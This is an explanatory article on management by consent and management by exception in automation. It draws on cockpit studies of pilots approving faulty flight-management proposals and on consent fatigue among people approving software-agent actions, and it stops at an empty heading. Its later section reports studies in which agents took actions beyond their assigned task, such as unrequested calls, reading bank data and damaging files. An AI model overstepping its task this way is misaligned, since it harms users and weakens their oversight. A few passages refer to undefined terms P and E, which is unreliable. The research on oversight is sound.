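# Management by consent and management by exception in automated systems

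## The two arrangements and where the distinction came from

Management by consent and management by exception are two ways of dividing decisions between an automated system and the person who supervises it. Under management by consent, the system proposes an action and waits for the person's approval. Under management by exception, the system acts on its own unless the person stops or reverses the action. Aviation researchers applied the terms to cockpit automation around 1990, when computers could already fly most of a trip and designers had to decide which steps a computer could take without approval. Air traffic controllers, drone crews and programmers who work with software agents now face the same question.

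The operator is the person who supervises the automation, such as a pilot, a controller or a software user. A proposal is an action that the automation has worked out and announced but not yet carried out. The operator can approve a proposal, which lets it go ahead, or veto it, which stops it before it starts. The operator can also override an action that is already under way by halting or undoing it.

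### From manual control to autonomous operation

Charles Billings, of NASA's Ames Research Center, defined both arrangements for cockpit designers, airlines and pilots in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). He was responding to a 1989 complaint from the US airlines' trade association that the industry lacked a scientifically based account of which tasks belong to the machine and which to the pilot. Accident rates had held steady or fallen, but Billings saw a new kind of accident. In some cases the automation had worked as designed, but in a mode that was wrong for the circumstances. In others a warning device had failed, and the crew, who had come to rely on it, had apparently skipped the check it was meant to back up.

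Billings's remedy starts from the pilot's responsibility for the safety of the flight. Because pilots are responsible, they must be in command, and to command they must be involved. Billings took involvement to mean an active role, either flying the aircraft or managing whatever flies it. Pilots cannot be usefully involved without information about what the automation is doing. Most of what he says about consent and exception follows from the requirement that pilots be involved.

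Billings ordered the possible arrangements by how directly the pilot takes part. At one end, the pilot flies by hand with no help. A little further along, the pilot still flies by hand, but hydraulics amplify the force on the controls and displays show where to steer. Then comes shared control, as on the Airbus A320, where the pilot moves a stick and computers reshape the input before it reaches the wings. In management by delegation, the pilot hands the steering to an autopilot and gives it a heading, an altitude or a speed to hold. From there on, Billings counts the pilot as a manager more than a controller. Management by consent comes next, followed by management by exception. At the far end is autonomous operation, in which equipment follows its designers' instructions and the pilot neither directs it nor needs to attend to it. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11, then new, came close to this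 with its hydraulic, electrical and similar systems. After most component failures, it rearranged them itself and told the crew the result.

No aircraft in 1991 was fully manual or fully automatic. Even an airliner flown by hand had yaw dampers, which automatically suppress side-to-side swinging, and a remotely piloted vehicle still had a person steering it.

An aircraft can also occupy more than one place on the range. The A320 combined shared control of the stick with limits on bank angle and pitch that the pilot could not exceed without switching off some of the flight control computers. It flew most of a programmed route without further input from the crew, but at one point on the route it waited for them to act. So "consent" and "exception" describe how a particular action starts, and a single machine can use both within the same hour. Billings noticed that pilots also mix levels, for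 instance by setting the thrust by hand while an autopilot steers.

### Consent, and the descent that waits

The A320 waited at the start of its descent. This was notable because the flight management system, the onboard computer that stores the route and steers the aircraft along it, can guide the aircraft vertically as well as laterally. The Flight Safety Foundation separates two kinds of guidance on a modern flight deck. With selected guidance, the aircraft follows targets that the crew enter on a control panel, which is delegation in Billings's terms. With guidance from the flight management system, the aircraft follows a stored path, and the system works out the best speeds and altitudes for it. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, points out that a crew can program the system before the aircraft leaves the gate and then have navigation for the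 whole flight.

Such a computer already has the descent in its plan and does not technically need anyone's approval to begin it. But the A320 would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. Billings knew of no earlier case in which a manufacturer had built a consent requirement into an aircraft.

His definition is narrower than the phrase suggests. Under management by consent, the automation receives goals and then runs by itself, but it needs the manager's consent before it begins a new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The pilot does not approve every turn, and between these approvals the automation works much as it would under management by exception.

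Billings favored management by consent because a pilot who must approve each phase stays involved, learns what the system is about to do, and has a chance to object. He expected consent to matter more as "smart" decision aids reached the cockpit, because crews would need to watch such aids closely for a long time, and requiring consent is one way to do that and to limit the aids' influence.

Billings's remarks on boredom give a further reason for management by consent. Crews have very little to do on long automatic flights, and he observed that even capable, motivated pilots get tired, lose concentration and worry about things at home. Pilots resent chores whose only purpose is to prove that somebody is awake, and they find ways round them. A task will hold their attention only if it matters to the flight and they can see that it does. Approving the start of a descent meets both conditions,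 so Billings suggested that designers might use consent in place of exception to make sure that pilots enable each successive phase.

Billings was not sure that management by consent would work. He wrote that consent had to be informed, and he called for research into how to use it "without the consent becoming perfunctory". In his guidelines, he admitted that nobody yet knew how to prevent this. He gave the example of flight management systems, which look up the critical speeds for approach and landing in stored tables. To make sure pilots know those speeds, a designer can make them type the numbers in, or can show them the numbers and ask them to verify them. Verifying takes less time, but Billings suspected that it might also be less effective. Most approval prompts ask for verification. Later simulator work partly supported his suspicion, as pilots did miss faults in what the automation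 showed them, particularly when short of time.

In an aside, Billings stretched the idea of consent too far, remarking that even the yaw damper in an older airliner could be argued to operate by consent because pilots can switch it off. By that reasoning, nearly everything with an off switch would qualify, and management by exception would no longer be a separate category. Later researchers used the term more narrowly. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter, who surveyed 206 airline pilots for *Automation management strategies*, treated consent, exception and full automation as three separate strategies. They counted an arrangement as consent only if the automation could not act until it had received the pilot's explicit consent.

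### Exception, from the manager's desk to the cockpit

Management by exception is much older than the computer. In *Shop Management*, Frederick Taylor (1911), an American engineer who reorganised factory work, described a sight he found common and sad, the manager of a large business swamped by letters and reports, initialling every one in the belief that this kept him in close touch with the whole firm. Taylor thought the manager should instead receive only condensed summaries, in which an assistant had already pointed out every departure from past averages, good or bad. The manager could then get a full view of progress in a few minutes and spend the rest of the day considering broader policy and studying the character and fitness of the important men under him.

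The man Taylor watched, with his ocean of letters, was practising management by consent badly. He was giving the perfunctory approval that Billings worried about eighty years later.

The exception principle passed from factory management to automation through the study of supervisory control, in which people control a process through computers that do the detailed work. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces the principle back to writing on management from 1886 and describes how firms used it for decades to watch quality, staff morale and financial ratios. Researchers on supervisory control took it up in the mid-1970s. A computer could easily do the job of Taylor's assistant. By 1988 Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, had stated the principle for both settings, saying that managers should be left alone while things go according to plan and that "lower-level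 managers or computers" should flag any departure from it. By the 1990s planners of air traffic control wanted to apply it to controllers. Aircraft would mostly choose their own routes and keep their own distance from one another, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong.

Billings defined management by exception for pilots as a situation in which the automation can perform every action the mission requires, and does so unless the pilot takes exception. His example was the flight management system, which flies the entire trip from its stored instructions until the pilots enter and enable a new goal. They often have to do this when air traffic control changes the route, especially during descent into a busy area.

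The meaning of "exception" changed between Taylor and Billings. For Taylor, an exception is a departure from the norm in the work, which an assistant must find and bring to the manager. For Billings, it is the pilot's own objection, and nobody has to bring anything to the pilot's attention. A factory manager who hears nothing has some reassurance, because an assistant has read the reports and found nothing odd. Silence is less reassuring for a pilot, because the flight management system may be correctly carrying out a wrong instruction. Olson adds that the instruction may be hours old, and that on long flights with relief crews, the pilots now watching may not be the ones who entered it.

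### Levels 5 and 6, and the two forms of exception

Engineers often place the two arrangements on a ten-level scale of the relation between person and computer by Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, reproduces the scale. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. Management by consent is level 5, where the computer suggests one action and carries it out if the person approves. Management by exception is level 6, where the computer allows the person "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The computer can make the same suggestion at both levels, but if the person does nothing, it acts only at level 6.

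Level 6 is only one form of management by exception, though. It covers the timed veto, in which the automation announces an action and begins it after a set time unless the operator vetoes it first. Because the operator is judging a plan that has not started, a veto leaves nothing to undo.

An override happens after the automation has started acting, either because there was no such pause or because the operator did not use it. The operator has to notice from the automation's behaviour that something is wrong, work out what, and then stop or reverse the action from whatever state the aircraft has reached. There is no set time limit for overriding, but the consequences of waiting can get worse by the second. Stopping the action may also take more than pressing one switch. Olson reports a study of pilots in highly automated cockpits in which more than three quarters of the difficulties they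 described in overriding the automation involved reprogramming it, and the rest involved taking over by hand.

Sheridan's scale has no level for the override. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, which the National Research Council takes to mean that the person cannot influence the decision at all. Billings's pilot can give the flight management system a new goal at any moment, and so fits neither level 6 nor level 7 comfortably. Equating management by exception with level 6 therefore includes the veto but leaves out the override, which is how pilots in 1991 mostly intervened.

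### What silence does

Suppose an airliner cruising at 35,000 feet must descend to 10,000 feet by a certain point near its destination. The flight management system has placed the start of the descent 80 nautical miles before that point, so the aircraft must lose a little over 300 feet per nautical mile. It covers seven and a half nautical miles a minute. (The figures are invented and rounded.) As the aircraft reaches the start of the descent, a call from the cabin distracts the pilot, who touches nothing for four minutes.

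Under management by consent the aircraft stays at 35,000 feet. After four minutes it is 30 miles past the place where it should have started down, with 50 miles left to lose the same 25,000 feet. It now has to descend 500 feet a mile, about 60 percent steeper than planned. The crew may be able to fly that with the speed brakes out, or they may have to ask the controller for extra distance. The flight loses time and fuel, and a controller who expected the aircraft to leave its altitude has to work around it. If the pilot still does not respond, the problem keeps growing, but slowly enough to leave several chances to notice it.

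Under management by exception, the descent starts on time even if the pilot is on a cabin call and doesn't respond. The arrangement is attractive because the stored plan is right on most flights, so the aircraft is where it should be when the pilot finishes the call.

However, the plan may be out of date. Controllers can send instructions by data link, a system of digital text messages between controllers and aircraft, and the crew can load some of these straight into the flight management system. Billings, writing before data link had arrived, expected it to make clearances available to that computer as well as to the pilots. Suppose a message arrives during the cabin call telling the crew to stay at 35,000 feet because of traffic below, and nobody reads or loads it. The flight management system still holds the old descent. Under management by exception, the aircraft descends at roughly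 2,300 feet a minute, so it loses 1,000 feet, the normal vertical spacing between aircraft, in about 26 seconds. By the end of the four minutes it has passed through more than 9,000 feet of airspace that the controller may have assigned to other aircraft. Under management by consent, the unread message does no harm because the aircraft is still at the altitude the controller wants.

Crews do get distracted for that long. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was so preoccupied with a burned-out landing gear light that it failed to notice a gradual descent, and the aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades. Olson cites the crash as an example of attention narrowing under load. He also notes that as automation took over direct control of aircraft, pilots made fewer wrong control inputs but more errors of omission, in which they failed to act when they should have. When a pilot fails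 to respond, management by consent holds back the automation's proposal even if it is good, while management by exception lets the action through even if it is bad. Consent would become the more dangerous arrangement if the aircraft had to leave its altitude at once, for example after losing cabin pressure, so the choice depends heavily on what happens when nobody answers.

A pilot's silence is also ambiguous. Billings observed that when a pilot consciously decides to do nothing, the decision "cannot be differentiated from a failure to do something". The pilot in the example might have stayed quiet because the plan looked right, because the cabin crew had called, or because the pilot was asleep. Under management by exception, the aircraft descends on time in all three cases, so its behaviour does not show which one occurred. Under management by consent, the aircraft stays level in all three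 cases, but level flight past the planned descent point is a visible sign that something needs attention, and the automation can repeat its prompt before it acts. When the pilot does press the button, this shows that somebody was there, but not that the pilot had read the message about the traffic below.

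## How an approval is made, and why pilots approve faulty proposals

Billings wanted informed approval, in which the pilot understands what the automation will do and has compared it with what the flight needs. At the end of the 1990s, Olson and Sarter gave airline pilots in a simulator a series of proposals, each with a deliberate fault, and the pilots often approved them.

### The steps of one approval

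Data link is a convenient example because the steps are separate. A controller sends a clearance, an instruction to fly a particular route or altitude, and the text appears on a cockpit screen. If the aircraft can load that type of message, a pilot presses a key marked "load". The flight management system copies the clearance into its stored route and works out a new path. On Boeing aircraft this path is provisional, and therefore a proposal in the sense used here, until a pilot presses another key to execute it. Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, noted that every data link system then being designed kept this final authorization.

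The pilot also answers the controller, usually with "wilco", short for "will comply". A crew can send that reply and then forget to load the clearance, or load it and never read what the computer produced from it.

Before pressing the execute key, the pilot has to find the proposal on the displays, work out what it should contain, compare the two, and decide whether to approve it.

Finding the proposal can be difficult because the flight management system holds far more data than its small screen can show at once. A pilot must realise that a particular item matters and remember which page it is on. Olson reports that in his own simulator work, nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the page with the evidence of a fault still missed it. He blames the cluttered screen, which was full of numbers that looked alike.

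To form an expectation, the pilot has to predict how the computer will treat the instruction, and pilots often don't know the computer well enough. Some knowledge is inert, meaning that a pilot learned it in training but cannot recall it when needed. Olson gives the example of programming a holding pattern. Pilots may also be wrong about the mode the automation is in. In January 1992 the crew of an A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to set a descent angle of about three degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, took the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, and flew the aircraft into the ground several miles short of the runway.

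Sometimes pilots know what to expect but don't check the computer's proposal against it. In December 1995, an American Airlines 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The crew had just accepted an unplanned straight-in approach and were short of time. They meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, close to the airport, and typed "R". The computer took this as the Romeo beacon in Bogotá, 132 nautical miles away. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the first officer did not verify the entry and neither pilot verified its effect on the flight path. The aircraft turned almost right round while descending among mountains, and Olson estimates that the crew took almost a minute to notice the turn.

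A pilot can make the wrong decision even after a good comparison, because odd clearances are often correct. Controllers, for example, route aircraft around traffic that the crew cannot see. One of Hahn and Hansman's pilots said that crews flying into New York "expect anything". A pilot who spots something strange must therefore judge whether it is a mistake or has a reason nobody has explained. In a survey of 318 Boeing 747-400 pilots by Smith and colleagues (2001), 36 percent had rejected a data link clearance on at least one flight because they could not tell what it was for.

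### Goal conflicts and implementation conflicts

Before a loaded clearance reaches the pilot, the controller decides what the aircraft should do, and the flight management system turns that decision into a path. Either can introduce a fault. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguished these two sources of fault because earlier work on conflict detection had not, and because pilots they had surveyed described trouble with both.

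In a goal conflict, the aim of the clearance is wrong for the situation. Olson and Sarter call the goal inappropriate if it conflicts with regulations or other constraints on the flight, and impossible if it conflicts with the aircraft's current state. For example, an instruction to "descend" to 10,000 feet is impossible for an aircraft at 9,000 feet.

In an implementation conflict, the aim is acceptable, but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect. It may do less than expected, such as loading only part of a message, or more, such as changing something nobody asked it to change. It may also do the task in an unexpected or undesirable way.

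To catch a goal conflict, a pilot needs to know the aircraft's position, the weather, and the destination's runways, whereas catching an implementation conflict requires knowledge of the software. A pilot who understands the flight very well can therefore read a clearance, correctly judge it sensible, and approve a path that doesn't match it.

### Thirty pilots and eight descents

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, caused either by incompatible goals in the clearance or by the flight deck automation implementing a reasonable clearance inappropriately. Olson and Sarter also varied the time pressure and whether the display showed clearances as text or graphics, and they recorded the pilots' spoken commentary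 and actions. Their 1999 paper adds another factor, gating, which is whether the aircraft could load a clearance directly from the message.

The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, so they did not refuse the proposals or intervene afterwards. They did worse under time pressure and particularly badly on implementation conflicts. Among these, they were most likely to miss cases in which the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter's abstract gives the direction of each effect but no detection rates, so it can be used to rank the conditions but not to estimate how many faulty proposals a crew would approve.

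Olson's (1999) doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, supervised by Sarter, covers the same factors and reports nearly the same findings as the two papers. All three very probably describe the same simulator work, so their agreement should not count as replication.

In Olson's accounts of this work, pilots with between 600 and 1,500 hours on their current aircraft were the least likely to notice that the data link system had behaved inappropriately. Olson suggests that they had forgotten part of their initial training and had not yet seen enough on the job to replace it. If he is right, pilots can be more vulnerable a year or two after qualifying than when they first qualify. Olson also cites a review which found that people in a hurry use less information or use it more shallowly, give more weight to the sources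 they already think important, and settle on one strategy. All of these make a quick look at the expected item more likely.

In other checking jobs too, time pressure increases missed problems more than false alarms. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy was 90.4 percent under low time pressure and 83.7 percent under high time pressure. It fell by 9.4 percentage points on luggage that contained a target and by 4.0 points on luggage that did not. A screener who misses a target makes the same kind of error as a pilot who approves a faulty proposal.

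### The runway change that deletes the altitude limits

Olson's best example of automation doing more than expected comes from the 757's flight management system, which deletes all the altitude limits stored for the descent when the crew select a different landing runway. Many other Boeing aircraft have the same feature.

The designers made the software clear the old descent when a crew changes runways because they assumed the crew would build a new one. A change of runway often means landing in the opposite direction, for which the old descent's limits would be wrong, and the software has no way to find out whether the crew wants a new descent. The designers had not allowed for the sidestep, in which a controller moves an aircraft to a parallel runway and expects it to keep to every limit it already had.

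Suppose an airliner is at 18,000 feet, 60 nautical miles from its runway at a sea-level airport. It must be at 10,000 feet by a point 40 miles out, because the controller has other traffic crossing beyond that point at 11,000. That means losing 8,000 feet in 20 miles, or 400 feet per mile, and the flight management system has planned this descent. The controller now offers the parallel runway. The pilot selects it, sees the new runway on the screen and a small sideways shift in the path on the map, and presses the execute key.

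The 10,000-foot limit is gone, so the computer now plans a steady descent from the aircraft's position to the runway, 18,000 feet over 60 miles, or 300 feet per mile. The aircraft is descending on the right track towards the right runway. At five miles a minute, it is only 500 feet too high after the first minute, and a pilot who glances at the altimeter will not notice the error without having worked out what it should read. At the 40-mile point the aircraft is at 12,000 feet, 2,000 feet above the limit. A little over three miles later it descends through 11,000 feet, the altitude of the crossing traffic.

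Olson reports that pilots often miss the deletion because they do not check for it, but the pilot in the example did check. The problem is how pilots check, which changed with the arrival of highly automated cockpits. Pilots used to scan all their instruments. Sarter and Woods found in their work on A320 crews that pilots now look at particular indications to confirm that the automation is doing what they expect. Olson calls this expectation-based monitoring.

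Such a check can reveal missing changes but not extra ones, because the pilot looks in the proposal only for the changes they expect. In the example, if the new runway had failed to appear, the pilot would have looked for it and noticed that it was missing. But the pilot expected only the new runway and the shifted path, and found both, so they never looked for the deletion of the altitude limits.

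To find the extra item, the pilot would have to go through P instead, or through everything in the flight plan that should have stayed the same. That list is long and spread over many pages, and the pilot has no reason to start reading it. This explains why Olson and Sarter found that extra actions were the hardest to catch. It also fits their explanation that the system gave poor feedback and pilots had difficulty forming expectations about what it would do next. A pilot who knows the deletion rule can add "put the limits back" to E, and then the ordinary check works, but this protects only against surprises that somebody has already found and taught.

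### Trust and automation bias

Olson's dissertation links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automated systems. A pilot who trusts controllers will explain away an odd clearance by assuming that the controller had a good reason for it, which is usually true.

The effect of distrusting automation is more surprising, since one might expect a suspicious pilot to check more carefully. Olson attributes his results in general to pilots' inability to form expectations that could guide their monitoring, and that may apply here. Pilots who distrust the flight management system may use it less, know it less well, and have vaguer ideas of what it should do. Poor understanding could also cause the distrust, because pilots who understand the system poorly may be surprised by it more often. In either case, a suspicious pilot who does not know what the system should do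 has nothing definite to compare with the proposal.

This complicates the usual explanation for why people approve faulty proposals, which is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system presents instead of looking at the evidence and weighing it oneself. A pilot with automation bias has contrary evidence available and either doesn't seek it out or defers to the computer, whereas in the runway change the pilot looks but misses the fault.

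Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied pilots using a cockpit aid that suggested route changes. In some situations the aid did not account for where hazardous weather was heading, but pilots often followed its risky suggestions anyway. In Olson's interpretation, the pilots had the authority to refuse, but it was of little use because the aid's reasoning was too complicated for them to assess in flight. He expects people in that position both to accept bad proposals blindly and to interfere with good ones.

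Simulator studies by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and K. J. Korte (1994) similarly found that once pilots had delegated a task to automation, they often monitored it too poorly to detect problems. Airlines have long had one pilot confirm what the other has entered. Mosier and Skitka later tested whether crews do better than individuals, and Olson draws on their work when he says that the second pilot catches relatively few errors, because both pilots have much the same picture of the situation and of the automation. For example, if neither pilot knows that the altitude limits vanish, neither will check for them.

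Time pressure probably makes automation bias worse, though the evidence for this comes from a different job. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people deciding whether two faces match rely more on recognition software when they are short of time. Pilots in a busy descent have more to lose from a wrong answer than those participants, and more training, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

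### Loading a clearance with one key

Typing a clearance into the flight management system is slow and error-prone. Loading it from the message with a single keypress removes both problems, but Billings suspected that checking numbers on a screen works less well than typing them in.

Olson found that pilots who used a system that automatically loaded clearances into the flight management system and the autopilot's control panel knew less about the current state of their aircraft. They were also less likely to catch an impossible clearance, which told them to descend to an altitude above them. If the aircraft is at 9,000 feet and the pilot approves a "descent" to 10,000, the autopilot climbs. Pilots who experienced this climb were slow to intervene, and some tried to troubleshoot the autopilot, which they presumed to be faulty. Because they had not known their altitude, they could not tell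 that the autopilot was following the clearance.

Hahn and Hansman's results point in the opposite direction. Their study was prompted by an earlier experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which Chandra gave six transport pilots a total of 60 faulty clearances. Automation made those pilots faster and seemed to make them worse at spotting the faults. But each way of presenting a clearance had its own fixed procedure, so nobody could tell whether the presentation or the procedure was responsible. Hahn and Hansman varied the two separately. Nine airline pilots, qualified on the 757 and 767, received clearances by voice, as text or as graphics. Some clearances loaded automatically, and the pilots typed in others. The researchers mixed faulty clearances in with acceptable ones. Some of the faulty ones led into thunderstorms, and others contained routing errors, such as sending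 a flight bound for Washington National towards "runway 13", which exists at Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, but not at Washington.

The pilots detected 64 percent of the routing errors when the clearance loaded automatically and 42 percent when they had to type it in. Hahn and Hansman think that typing took up attention that pilots needed to consider where the route led. Their evidence is thin, because only 52 routing errors remained after they discarded an ambiguous type, too few to make the difference statistically significant. They also warned that their simulator's keypad unit differed from the one in the pilots' own aircraft, which may have made manual entry harder.

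Both findings could be true. Hahn and Hansman's pilots needed to see that a route made no sense, and spending less time typing helps with that. Olson's pilots needed to know the aircraft's current altitude, which pilots pick up by handling the numbers. Olson suggests that automation can improve awareness of the general route while weakening awareness of the details of control. Neither experiment tested this trade-off directly.

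### Errors with data link clearances in service

Data link is now in routine use over the oceans and in parts of domestic airspace, and it produces errors much like those seen in simulators. In *Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Cardosi and Lennertz (2022) reviewed more than 4,000 official reports of incidents in oceanic and other en route airspace, and found that some pilots had read what they expected to see. One crew asked for a block of altitudes from 34,000 to 36,000 feet because of weather. The controller cleared them for 34,000 to 35,000. They replied "wilco", but the aircraft was later at 35,900 feet. The pilot called in afterwards and said that they had misread the message.

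Revised routes cause similar trouble, because a revision may differ from the old route at a single point. One crew received a route to waypoint AIR by way of waypoint APE, but flew directly to AIR. The pilot attributed the error to expectation bias. He had missed "the one and only mention of APE", on the bottom line, and so had the other pilot. In another report, a pilot and copilot reviewed the reissued clearance together and both concluded that it did not include a waypoint that was in fact there. These cases support Olson's doubts about the second crew member.

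By far the most common misreading involved conditional clearances, which tell a crew to do something at a later time or place. One crew asked at about 17:40 for a climb to 38,000 feet. At 17:42 the controller told them to stay at 36,000 feet, start climbing at 17:55, and reach 38,000 by 18:02. Two minutes later they reported that they were level at 38,000, eleven minutes before they should have started climbing. Controllers send the plain instruction to reach an altitude by a certain time 43 times more often than the instruction to start climbing at a certain time. Crews have learned to act on the familiar instruction at once, and when both arrive together they tend to see only that one. The automation plays no part in this error, but the error comes from the same habit as the missed altitude limits, which is that pilots stop reading once they recognise the part of the message they expected.

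Cardosi and Lennertz's material cannot show how often any of this happens. It consists of reports of problems, with no count of the clearances that crews handled correctly, and many reports do not record whether the crew loaded the clearance or typed it.

The best figures on loading are from the Smith survey, which is now 25 years old and covered one type of aircraft on South Pacific routes. Of the 90 pilots who had received loadable clearances, 36 percent rated it moderately difficult or difficult to predict which parts of a message would load. About a quarter had similar trouble knowing where to review the changes. A partial load is an implementation conflict in which the automation does less than expected. By the reasoning above, pilots should catch it more easily than a silent deletion. But they will catch it only if they look for each part of the clearance, and a pilot who believes the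 whole message has loaded has no reason to do that. Cardosi and Lennertz conclude that loading reduces data entry errors but adds the task of working out what is still missing.

### Whether better displays repair the check

A good display can make some faults much easier to notice. When Hahn and Hansman drew each new route on the map display, over the weather radar picture, their pilots immediately spotted every clearance into a thunderstorm. They immediately spotted 52 percent of such clearances when they received them as text and 56 percent when they received them by voice. They caught nearly all the rest later in the procedure, missing only 3 of 83 in total. Across all types of fault, the pilots detected 91 percent with graphics, 78 percent with text and 76 percent by voice, though the experiment was too small to establish the overall difference statistically. Hahn and Hansman recommended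 combining graphics with text.

Every fault in that experiment was a goal conflict, in which the clearance itself was wrong. A map suits these faults because it shows the proposed route beside whatever it conflicts with. Routing errors were harder to catch. Pilots caught only 55 percent of them across all conditions, since a picture of the surroundings doesn't show that a runway number belongs to another airport.

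The case for graphics is weaker for implementation conflicts. Olson and Sarter compared text with graphics, but Olson lists conflict type, time pressure and trust as the factors contributing to poor detection, and does not include display design. This is weak evidence, but it is plausible because a map drawn from above can show the sideways shift to a parallel runway but not the removal of an altitude limit. Olson hoped for displays that draw the descent from the side, so the pilot could see the path pass above the point it used to pass through. He also wanted colour changes, flashing or sounds to mark anything the automation had altered. Marking the alterations spares the pilot the search through P, because the display picks out the items in P that were not there before.

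Marks of this kind depend on pilots reading them as the designers intended. To stop crews overlooking revised routes, the ground system began to add the words "load new route" to such messages. One pilot who then flew the wrong route explained that he was used to seeing the word "revised". He did not see it, so he assumed that nothing had changed. Pilots also occasionally receive "revised" clearances identical to the ones they already have, which teaches them that the label may mean nothing. (The next section deals with what repeated requests do to checking.)

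Another approach is to have a computer do the comparing instead of the pilot. Cha and Funk built an experimental system, the agenda manager, that inferred pilots' goals from what they said and did and compared them with the automation's goals. Olson considered this a promising direction but only a partial success, because a computer that guesses the pilot's intention wrongly will raise false alarms or miss real conflicts.

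A simpler version already works over the North Atlantic. In 2020 the region's safety group recorded 133 deviations and near-deviations. In 24 of them, the crew flew, or were about to fly, their original flight plan instead of the cleared route. Controllers caught 19 of the 24 before the aircraft left its cleared route, alerted either by an automatic report that the aircraft's stored route did not match the clearance or by an exchange of messages confirming the route. Because this check compares the stored route with the clearance item by item, it does not depend on what the pilot expects to find. But it does not help with a goal conflict, because a wrong clearance will still match if the crew loaded it correctly.

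## What repeated approval requests do to checking

The pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulator judged one proposal at a time. A programmer who supervises a software agent, a program that carries out a task by running commands on the programmer's computer, may have to judge hundreds in one sitting. So many requests leave less time for each, and they weaken the habit of checking because nearly all of them turn out to be harmless. The resulting decline in checking is called consent fatigue. Either a lack of time or a weakened habit can make an operator check badly, even without the other.

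### The time that approvals take

The share of an operator's time spent on approvals is the request rate multiplied by the time each check takes. If a check takes 20 seconds, one request a minute uses a third of the operator's time, and three use all of it. At four a minute, the operator falls another 20 seconds behind every minute.

Requests start to wait well before checking takes up all of the operator's time, because they don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each check takes exactly 20 seconds, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 5 seconds before the operator starts on a new request at one request per minute. The wait rises to 20 seconds at two per minute and 90 seconds at 2.7 per minute, when checking takes 90 percent of the operator's time. An aircraft may pass its planned descent point while its proposal waits behind others. Requests also bunch together at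 bad moments, such as during a late runway change.

A coding agent usually stops until its user answers, so requests from a single agent do not queue up, but the agent is idle during each check. If it works for 10 seconds between requests and each check takes 20, it is idle for two thirds of the time while the user checks. One practitioner complained that approvals defeat the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

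By the same formula, a programmer who refuses to spend that long on approvals has less time for each one. If they give approvals a quarter of each minute and get three requests a minute, they have five seconds for each. That may be enough to recognise a familiar command, but not to work out what an unfamiliar one would do. The short checks result from the rate of requests, not carelessness. The same programmer could return to 20-second checks if the requests slowed to one every 80 seconds.

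Twenty seconds is an assumption, and real checks can be much shorter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. The 34 participants who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, one request a minute takes up 13 percent of the operator's time, and seven or eight a minute take up all of it.

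Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, and in those eight-second checks the participants blocked only about 60 percent of them. They may have wanted some of the extra actions they approved. Thirty of the 34 approved a phone call to the airport that nobody had requested, but only 12 let the assistant read recent bank transactions. The participants had no other work competing for their attention, and the prompts described each action in plain words, whereas a programmer often has to interpret the command itself.

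*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes coding sessions with hundreds of prompts. Two hundred prompts would take 67 minutes at 20 seconds each, or 27 minutes at Yan's eight seconds. Both figures are minimums because they leave out the time a programmer needs to resume interrupted work.

### When nearly every request is harmless

In an invented example, an operator receives 200 requests over an eight-hour day, and two of them are harmful. A real check takes 20 seconds and always catches a harmful request. Without a real check, the request goes through. The chance of a real check is 0.9 at first, but it falls to 0.3 after some weeks of harmless requests.

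| | At first | After some weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a real check | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Time spent on real checks per day | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Harmful requests approved per day, on average | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Chance that at least one gets through in a day | 19 percent | 91 percent |
| Share of all requests approved | 99.1 percent | 99.7 percent |

Harmful approvals rise sevenfold, from about one to seven in a five-day week. Workload cannot explain the rise, because checking all 200 requests properly would take only 14 percent of the day. An employer who looked only at the approval rate, shown in the last row, would see a change of about half a percentage point, which could easily come from a slightly different mix of requests.

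The habit forms because skipping a check almost never causes visible harm. In the example, 99 requests out of 100 are harmless, so the operator who approves without reading is nearly always right. Operators may also learn little from a mistake if its effects stay hidden. Zhong and colleagues could tell from some damage reports when users found out about the harm. In those reports, 83 percent of users noticed at once, 10 percent noticed later, and 8 percent had not noticed. People who never notice damage seldom report it, so the true share of hidden harm is probably larger.

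Skipping a check can also be sensible. Finding one harmful request in the example takes 100 checks of 20 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Checking everything wastes time if a harmful action takes ten minutes to repair, but it is worthwhile if the action would delete the only copy of a year's work. Of the damage that Zhong and colleagues could classify by recoverability, 31 percent was easy to undo and 40 percent could not be fully undone.

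A well-informed operator would check selectively, skimming requests to list files and reading requests to delete them. Less checking is a sign of consent fatigue only if the operator checks less than the risk justifies, which can't be determined from the number of approvals.

### Warnings and app permissions

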